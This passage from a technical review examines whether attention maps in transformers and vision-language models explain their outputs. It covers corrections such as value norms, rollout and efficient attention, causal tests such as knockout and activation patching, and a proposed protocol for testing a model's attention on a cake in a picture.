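Researchers have proposed several corrections, each addressing some of these problems. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) accounts for the values by replacing each attention weight α with ‖αf(x)‖, the length of the vector that the position adds to the output. The input vector is x, and f(x) is the value after the head's final matrix multiplication. In the example with 0.8 and 0.2, this correction gives the cake 17% of the total and the train 83%.

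The correction makes a large difference in BERT. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives very high weights to the token that separates two passages, although changing these weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's values tend to be small where its weights are high, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so it contributes little. Attention apparently goes to this token when a head has nothing useful to add. The separator is a textual example of an attention sink, and a map of the weights alone would make it look important.

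Value norms still leave out direction. If one patch adds 3 and another adds −3, each contribution has length 3, but they sum to zero. The measure also covers only one attention step at a time and doesn't show whether later layers use that step's output.

Attention rollout accounts for mixing across layers by multiplying the layers' attention matrices, which traces each position back to the original patches. To allow for residual connections, it usually counts half of each vector as coming from attention and half as coming from the vector already there. In the two-layer example, if the word draws only on itself in the first layer and the shares are rescaled to cover just the two patches, rollout gives the following result.

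| Calculation | Cake | Train |
|---|---|---|
| Second layer's attention weights | 90% | 10% |
| Both layers, without residual connections | 29% | 71% |
| Attention rollout, with residual connections counted as half | 60% | 40% |

Rollout reverses the ranking if it ignores residual connections and restores it if it counts them as half of each layer's output. The true proportion depends on the sizes of the vectors, as in the example with 10 and 0.48, and differs between layers and positions. Rollout also ignores the value vectors, usually averages over heads, and gives the same map whichever answer the researcher wants to explain.

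Gradient-weighted attention does depend on the answer. It multiplies each weight by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight, so a high weight scores close to zero if the output doesn't depend on it. In the single attention step above, the gradients are the values, 0.1 and 2, so the method gives the correct contributions of 0.08 and 0.40. Serrano and Smith used this product as one of their rankings, and it often took slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradients alone to change the decision. Versions for transformers typically set negative products to zero, average over the heads and then combine the layers.

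A gradient describes only the effect of a very small change. If several patches each show enough of the cake to make the answer certain, a small change to any one of them barely affects the output, so all of them can score close to zero. The attribution method Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by averaging gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the real one, much as Integrated Jacobians does for CLIP. Setting negative products to zero also removes evidence against an answer, such as a patch that makes "cake" less likely.

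### The defence from "efficient attention"

In *On explaining with attention matrices* (2024), Naim and Asher defend attention as an explanation. They first argue that attention must matter in tasks that depend on context, because without it a transformer could do no better than its other layers alone. This argument is convincing for the attention mechanism as a whole, but it doesn't show that the patch with the highest weight is the one that mattered.

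Their main contribution concerns the alternative weights. They accept that an explanation is weak if many different sets of weights give the same output, and such alternatives are unavoidable for long inputs. If a head's vectors have d entries, some different sets of weights over more than d + 1 positions must give the same output. The heads in ViT-B/16 have 64-entry vectors for 196 patches, so infinitely many sets of weights would give exactly the same output.

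Naim and Asher remove this ambiguity by splitting the weights into a part that affects the head's output and a part that cancels out. They call the first part efficient attention:

a_eff = projection of a onto the column space of [T, 1]

Here a is the list of attention weights for one position, T is the matrix of transformed values, and 1 is an added column of ones that keeps the total weight at 1. When two patches have the same value, the formula turns weights of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.5 and 0.5. It does the same to 0.1 and 0.9, which is right because the difference between these weights had no effect.

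Naim and Asher tested efficient weights on the models and datasets from 2019 and got almost the same predictions as with the original weights. Except on the smallest dataset, the alternative weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's procedure also produced nearly the same efficient weights as the originals. This answers part of the 2019 criticism, because some maps that looked very different differed mainly in ways that didn't affect the output.

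Efficient weights can be negative, which makes them harder to read as shares. Naim and Asher claim they never are, but their proof holds only for two positions. If three values are 1, 0 and −1 and the weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the efficient weights are about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The efficient weights in their experiments were also nearly uniform, so a heatmap of them would highlight very little.

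The step from weights to predictions is a bigger problem because, although two different sets of efficient weights always give different outputs from the attention head, later layers can turn those outputs into the same answer. Naim and Asher tested this step by replacing each weight a with 1 − a, and the predictions changed considerably. However, for a review of 179 words, the new weights would add up to 178 instead of 1. Unless they rescaled the weights, the size of the attention output alone could have changed the prediction. Naim and Asher also acknowledge that a complete explanation must include the residual connections and the other layers.

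### Attention and behaviour in recent language models

Two preprints from 2026 provide evidence from current language models, though not from models that process images. One of them, *Semantic Gravity Wells*, describes tests in which a language model was told not to use a particular word and sometimes used it anyway. The model's attention was nearly the same whether or not it used the word. Under the conditions that produced most of the failures, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. Averaging over heads and layers could have hidden a difference in a few important heads. Still, no one could have told from the averages alone whether the model would follow the instruction.

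*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how much attention five kinds of inserted text received from a model with whether each kind changed the model's behaviour. Only the kind that ranked third in attention had an effect. The comparison uses only 36 matched cases and averages attention over the heads in one layer, so it can't show that attention is generally unrelated to behaviour, but it is a counterexample to the idea that more attention means more influence.

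Kadem and Zheng (2026) take a middle position in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. They regard attention maps as a useful source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing the model and observing the output. If a map centred on the cake, researchers would have reason to test whether the cake matters. If changing the attention to the cake then changed the answer, that would support the map.

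Kadem and Zheng also explain why a negative result can mislead. If two attention heads each pass on enough information about the cake, disabling only one leaves the answer unchanged, so each looks unimportant even though disabling both may change the answer completely. Later layers can also compensate for a missing head, so researchers have to test heads in groups as well as one at a time.

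## What happens to the output when attention or image content is changed

Kadem and Zheng's advice to treat an attention map as a hypothesis also applies to models that process images. Suppose a vision-language model is given the picture of the boy's room and the words "the boy will eat the". It continues with "cake", and its attention map is centred on the cake. Researchers can cut the connection between the words and the cake, replace the model's internal representation of the cake with that of another object, or remove the cake's patches. Each change tests something different, and the results can seem to contradict each other.

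### Cutting, swapping and removing

In an attention knockout, the researcher cuts a connection by setting the score between one position's query and another position's key to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, that key's position gets a weight of exactly 0, and the other weights grow in proportion until they add up to 1. In the three-patch example, "eat" gave the cake 0.665, the train 0.245 and the balloon 0.090. Knocking out the cake raises the train to 0.73 and the balloon to 0.27, and changes the step's output from (0.67, 1.15) to (0, 3.42). Either the loss of the cake's contribution or the tripling of the balloon's could alter the answer.

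If the model fails without a connection, it needed that connection, but the knockout doesn't show what information the connection carried. The vectors at the cake's patches may contain the cake's identity, its place in the room or information from neighbouring patches, and the knockout blocks all of it.

Activation patching better shows what information the vectors contain. The researcher runs the model on two pictures with the same text, such as the boy's room with a cake and the same room with an apple instead. In another run on the cake picture, the researcher replaces the vectors at chosen positions in one layer with those from the apple run, then runs the later layers as usual. If the answer changes from "cake" to "apple", the replaced vectors contained information that the model uses to choose between the two answers.

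Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure this change with a restoration score. For the cake and the apple, it is

[P(apple | cake picture, patched) − P(apple | cake picture)] / [P(apple | apple picture) − P(apple | cake picture)]

If "apple" has a probability of 0.02 with the cake picture, 0.82 with the apple picture and 0.62 after patching, the score is (0.62 − 0.02) / (0.82 − 0.02) = 0.75. The replaced vectors account for three quarters of the difference in probability between the two pictures.

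To remove image content, researchers set the vectors of some patches to zero or replace them with noise. This affects every later step that uses those patches, so it tests the effect of the content at those positions through every path to the answer. But the image encoder may already have copied information about the cake to neighbouring patches, and a vector of zeros may be unlike any the model processed in training.

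| Intervention | What a changed answer shows | What an unchanged answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | The model needed the connection, or the larger remaining weights disturbed it | The model may normally use the connection but have another route |
| Patching from another picture | The replaced vectors can decide between the two answers | Other positions may carry the same information and outweigh them |
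| Removing patches | The model used something at those positions, or the unusual input disturbed it | Other patches may contain the same information |

### Two routes from the picture to the answer

Salazar and colleagues applied these methods mainly to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, and repeated the key tests on other models, including LLaVA 1.5. The tasks were to name an object, give its position relative to another object, and give its position in the picture. The pictures were either simple coloured shapes or photographs.

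Information from the picture can reach the answer by two routes. On the direct route, it moves from the image patches to the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. On the text route, it moves from the patches to the words of the question and then to the last position. To see which route prevailed, the researchers replaced the vectors of the question's words in all layers with those computed with a different picture. The words and the patches then carried conflicting information, so the answer could match only one of them.

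The table shows how often the answer followed the words, and how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the researchers blocked attention to the image in all layers.

| Task | Answers that followed the words | Last position cut off from the image | Question words cut off from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object, shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Name the object, photographs | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
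| Relative position, shapes | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relative position, photographs | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Position in the picture, shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position in the picture, photographs | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

When the model named objects in photographs, its answer followed the patches about 97% of the time, so the direct route prevailed. Yet blocking that route raised accuracy by 1.4 points, a net gain of two photographs out of 146. Someone who saw only the knockout result would have concluded that the model doesn't use the direct route to recognise objects.

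The text route could take over because the vectors of the question's words already contained the necessary information. Salazar and colleagues gave the model an image of noise but replaced these vectors with those from a run on the real picture. The model still named the object correctly for 81.9% of the photographs and all the pictures of shapes. They think such fallback routes explain why earlier knockout studies disagreed about how visual information reaches the answer.

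They also conclude that recognition normally relies entirely on the direct route. This goes somewhat further than their evidence, because the swap only shows which route prevails when the two disagree. In normal use the two routes carry the same information, and the answer may draw on both.

These results mean that an attention map's usefulness depends heavily on which word it is drawn from. For questions about relative position in photographs, cutting the last position off from the image lowered the score by only 1.5 points, so a map drawn from there would do little to explain the answers. Maps drawn from the question's words are more promising, because cutting those words off from the image lowered the score by 34.9 points.

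When the researchers listed the possible answers in the prompt, information about the object also began to travel by the text route, although merely rewording the prompt didn't cause this. The prompt's effect adds to the doubts about the Hong Kong test of LLaVA, which used different prompts to measure attention and to collect answers.

### Bright patches that hardly matter, and background that does

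Some patches with high weights are attention sinks, like the two corners that Zhang removed before comparing attention maps with gaze. Kang, Kim and colleagues reported in *See What You Are Told* (2025) that sinks are often irrelevant to the question and that removing them hardly affects performance. A patch of bare wall can therefore be among the brightest parts of a map yet have little influence on the answer. Sinks may still be useful in other tasks, and Salazar and colleagues cite research on whether they help preserve information about the picture's content.

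Patches away from the object can also matter more than a viewer would expect. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, measured how much single patches contribute to CLIP's similarity score. They added noise to a picture, which changed the score, and then restored the original vector of one patch in one layer. The patch's causal contribution is the share of the change that this undoes:

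Γ = (patched score − noisy score) / (clean score − noisy score)

The researchers compared each patch's contribution with how much the patch overlapped a box around the object named in the text. If CLIP relied mainly on the object, patches inside the box should have contributed most. Across 100 samples, the correlation was only 0.062. In six larger models, it ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09, depending on the model and how the researchers degraded the picture.

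The measure of overlap makes these correlations hard to interpret. It divides the area that the patch and the box share by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. In the paper's main example, from the query "the lady with the blue shirt", a patch has a contribution of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, but it could lie entirely on the lady. Recording whether each patch was inside the box would have avoided this problem. Kumar S and colleagues also found several other influential patches that didn't overlap with the box at all, which is better evidence. But the encoder mixes patches in every layer, so even these may have picked up information about the object. The study is preliminary and doesn't compare attention weights with causal contributions.

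*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the background matters. Its simplest pictures contain three coloured squares in a row, and the model must name the colour of the square to the left or right of another. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a square's position in the row from the vectors of its patches. When they applied the same classifier to the background, its predictions formed vertical strips of "left", "middle" and "right" around the squares.

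They then tested whether Qwen2-VL-7B uses this information. They used one picture with a red square on the left and a blue square on the right, and another with the colours swapped. In the first picture, they replaced the red square's vectors with those of the red square in the second, and did the same for the blue square. Each side kept its colour but now carried the position information of the opposite side.

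Replacing only the squares' own patches did not reliably change the answer. When the researchers also replaced the strips of background around the squares, the answer switched to the colour on the opposite side. General damage would not explain such a specific change, so the model evidently took the order of the squares partly from patches that show only background.

If someone asks a model which toy is to the left of the train, the carpet around the toys may affect its answer. An attention map centred on the toys could therefore match human gaze well and still miss part of what determined the answer. Random background patches are also a poor control because they may carry information that affects the answer.

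When Cui and colleagues removed the order information from the image vectors, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. Here too the model had another source of order information, which the middle layers of its language model had built up at the squares' own patches.

The researchers also strengthened the order information in photographs of many objects by adding their classifier's learned directions to every image vector. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors and 40.2% of Gemma-3-4b's, while random directions corrected 13.1% and 9.6%. The researchers set the strength of the change separately for each item, which inflates both results, but the large gap between them suggests that the additional corrections came from the order information itself.

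### The wolf, the moon and the sun

Attention weights can nevertheless strongly affect the answer, at least in some heads. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma3 on pictures that contradict common knowledge. One shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model has to continue "The wolf is howling at the". Adding the picture lowered the probability LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" from 78% to 17%, below the 26% it gave "sun".

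The researchers looked for the heads behind this shift by converting each head's output into scores for the possible next words. They selected the 20 heads that most favoured the answer in the picture and the 20 that most favoured the common-knowledge answer. At the last position, about 61% of the picture heads' attention went to the image, compared with 29% for the knowledge heads.

They then changed the attention weights of both groups of heads at the last position. To favour knowledge, they multiplied the picture heads' weights on the image by 1 − λ and the knowledge heads' weights on the text by 1 + λ, where λ sets the strength of the change. A negative λ favours the picture. With the picture present and the weights unchanged, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the common-knowledge answer in 27% of cases. Favouring knowledge raised this to 74%, and favouring the picture lowered it to 16%. The same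 change to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect, so the result depends on which heads are changed. For Gemma3, favouring knowledge raised the figure to 83%, from a baseline that the paper gives as both 24% and 18%.

This is good evidence that attention in these heads affects the answer. But because the researchers changed both groups together, the 74% doesn't show how much of the shift came from reducing attention to the image and how much from increasing attention to the text.

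Ortu and colleagues also tested whether the picture heads' attention maps show which patches matter, by setting the vectors of the patches with the highest weights to zero. Removing 10–30% of the patches sharply increased the rate of common-knowledge answers, which levelled off at around 80% as they removed more. Removing patches chosen by gradient size had a smaller effect, and removing random patches had hardly any. Attention was a better guide than gradients here, although gradients were usually better in Serrano and Smith's text classifiers. One likely reason for the difference is that Ortu and colleagues used only heads they had already linked to the answer, rather than an average over all heads.

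They argue that these heads deal specifically with conflicts between pictures and knowledge. Suppressing the picture heads' attention to the image didn't change accuracy on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, although removing the picture reduced accuracy to chance. However, the results from Salazar and colleagues suggest that the heads may normally help with such questions, and that other routes through the model may compensate when researchers suppress them.

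### Words written while attending to the right patches

In *VAttnPO*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) masked words that the model had written in its own reasoning. They left the image patches in place, so the experiment does not measure the effect of removing highly attended patches.

1. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B the correct answer to a question about a picture and recorded its attention to the image in one layer. The 20% of patches with the highest weights became the reference region.
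2. The model had also written its own reasoning and answer. For each token of the reasoning, the researchers measured how much of the attention to the image had fallen on the reference region just before the model wrote that token.
3. They selected the 15% of tokens with the highest share and prevented later positions from drawing on them.
4. They measured how much less likely the model's original answer became.

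Masking these tokens lowered the probability of the answer more than masking the same number of tokens with the lowest share (Cohen's d = 0.96), random tokens (1.01) or tokens from similar places in the text (0.85). Cohen's d is the average difference divided by its standard deviation, and all three values are large. The comparison with tokens from similar places is useful because words shortly before an answer may matter more anyway.

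In the experiment, tokens written while the model attended to the reference region tended to matter more for its answer, but this doesn't show that the attention made them matter. The model might attend to the cake just before writing "cake" and to nothing in particular before writing "therefore". Masking "cake" would then damage the answer more than masking "therefore", even if the model could have written "cake" without that attention. Comparing tokens of the same kind, such as nouns with other nouns, would help rule this out. Zheng and colleagues treat attention as a proxy, not as proof of a cause.

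For training, the reference was the model's whole attention pattern over the image when it was given the correct answer, instead of only the top 20% of patches. The method gives more credit to tokens whose attention resembles the reference and less to others, without changing the average credit for the whole response. The average score on six image tests rose to 73.50, compared with 70.97 for ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers shuffled the patches of the reference, the score was 70.46. The location of the attention therefore mattered here, whereas Shrestha and colleagues had found that random maps helped their model as much as human ones. But the reference came from the model's own attention, so the result doesn't show that human gaze would have helped. Two other models gained less, 0.91 and 0.56 points.

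### An attention map that users can edit

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) reports that vision-language models often attend to the right part of a picture even when they answer wrongly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) investigates the same mismatch. In such cases, the attention map shows where the evidence is, but the error arises elsewhere. Correcting a model's map and checking whether the answer improves would show how many errors come from attention, but changing one map in an ordinary transformer may have no effect.

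Rahmanzadehgervi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *TAB*, built a model in which such a change does affect the output. The model describes the difference between two pictures. They replaced the last image-comparison layer of CLIP4IDC, an existing model for this task, with a Transformer Attention Bottleneck (TAB), which all the visual information has to pass through.

- The bottleneck has one attention head instead of 12, so there is only one map for each picture, and no other head can pass on what it leaves out.
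- It has no residual connection around the attention step, so information can't bypass the map.
- Only one summary vector per picture continues to the part of the model that writes the caption.
- The attention weights cover the patches and the summary position itself. The model multiplies them by the total weight on the patches, so nothing passes through if that total is zero.

For example, if two patches have weights of 0.6 and 0.1 and the summary position has 0.3, the patches' total is 0.7. Multiplying each weight by this total gives 0.42 and 0.07 for the patches and 0.21 for the summary position. If the summary position has all the weight, every result is 0. The map can therefore be empty when nothing has changed, unlike an ordinary attention map over patches.

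The researchers also trained the map to point to the changed object, and trained the ordinary 12-head layer in the same way for comparison. They then edited the maps of both models. One edit removed all attention to the patches. The other placed attention on the changed object, only for pairs the model had described wrongly. The table shows the results for pairs of photographs that differ in one object.

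| Model and edit | Reports a change | Names the right object |
|---|---|---|
| TAB, no edit | 99.93% | 88.92% |
| TAB, attention removed | 0% | 0% |
| TAB, attention corrected | 100% | 91.49% |
| Ordinary layer, no edit | 99.97% | 89.78% |
| Ordinary layer, attention removed | 99.97% | 89.76% |
| Ordinary layer, attention corrected | 99.97% | 89.80% |

Editing the ordinary layer's attention left the captions almost unchanged, so a map of that attention would be little help in explaining them. Kewenig and colleagues did change CLIP's output by overwriting its attention, but they overwrote it in every layer. In TAB, the caption depended on the edited map. This was also true of a version the researchers hadn't trained on the locations of the changes, so the dependence probably comes from the layer's design.

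The result of removing attention largely follows from the design, because the model can't describe a change if no visual information reaches the caption. The corrected maps are more informative. They raised the share of correctly named objects by 2.57 points, but 8.51% of objects were still misnamed, so about three quarters of the naming errors remained even with attention on the changed object. Some may remain because the corrected map marks only one patch, which may be too little for a large object.

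Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues corrected only the wrong captions, so the edit could not have made a correct one worse. A useful further test would be to move the attention to an unrelated patch in pairs the model had described correctly. Even in TAB, the map shows which positions supplied the summary vector rather than which pixels mattered, because 11 transformer layers have already mixed the patches. TAB also requires a specially trained model, so it can't explain the answers of an existing BLIP or LLaVA model.

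### Testing the map of the cake

Researchers can test an existing model's attention map by combining these methods. They would need a few hundred scenes like the boy's room, since a single picture could give any result by chance. They should use half of the scenes to choose which heads, layer and word supply the map, and run the tests on the other half.

1. **Check that the picture matters.** Edit the cake out of the picture and compare the probability of "cake" after "the boy will eat the". If it is 0.70 with the cake and 0.40 without it, the cake in the picture accounts for at most 0.30, and no map can explain more than that.
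2. **Swap the cake's content.** Replace the vectors at the cake's patches with those from the same scene with an apple in its place. The probability should shift from "cake" to "apple". If it doesn't, repeat the swap with some of the surrounding background.
3. **Cut the attention that the map shows.** Knock out the connections from the chosen word to the cake's patches, first in the chosen heads and then in all heads. Then cut off all the other words from the same patches as well, in case the information takes another route.
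4. **Move the attention.** In a picture with both a cake and an apple, exchange the weights of their patches in the chosen heads. The total weight stays the same, and the model should now prefer "apple". This is better evidence than a knockout because damage alone would not produce that particular word.

As controls for steps 2 to 4, researchers should make the same changes to the train's patches, to randomly chosen heads, and to other patches with the same total attention weight as the cake's. They should also repeat the tests with "the boy will move the", where the cake has no special role. If the attention map explains how the verb leads to the cake, cutting the connections should reduce the probability of "cake" more after "eat" than after "move".

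| Result | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| "Cake" is just as likely without the cake in the picture | The text accounts for the answer, and the map doesn't explain it |
| The swap changes the answer, but no knockout does | The cake's patches can determine the answer, but the attention in the map isn't necessary for it |
| A knockout in the chosen heads has no effect, but one in all heads does | The attention matters, but other heads can replace the chosen ones |
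| Cutting the same weight elsewhere has the same effect | The model is sensitive to damage, and the cake has no special role |
| The swap, the knockout and the exchange of weights all shift the answer as expected, and the controls don't | The map explains the choice of "cake" in scenes of this kind |

These tests concern only the brightest part of the map. To test the rest, researchers can remove small groups of patches one after another and check whether groups with higher weights have larger effects on the probability of "cake". They should run the same check with a simple outline of the cake, a centre-only map and a human gaze heatmap. If the outline predicts the effects as well as the attention weights, the weights add no useful information beyond the cake's location.
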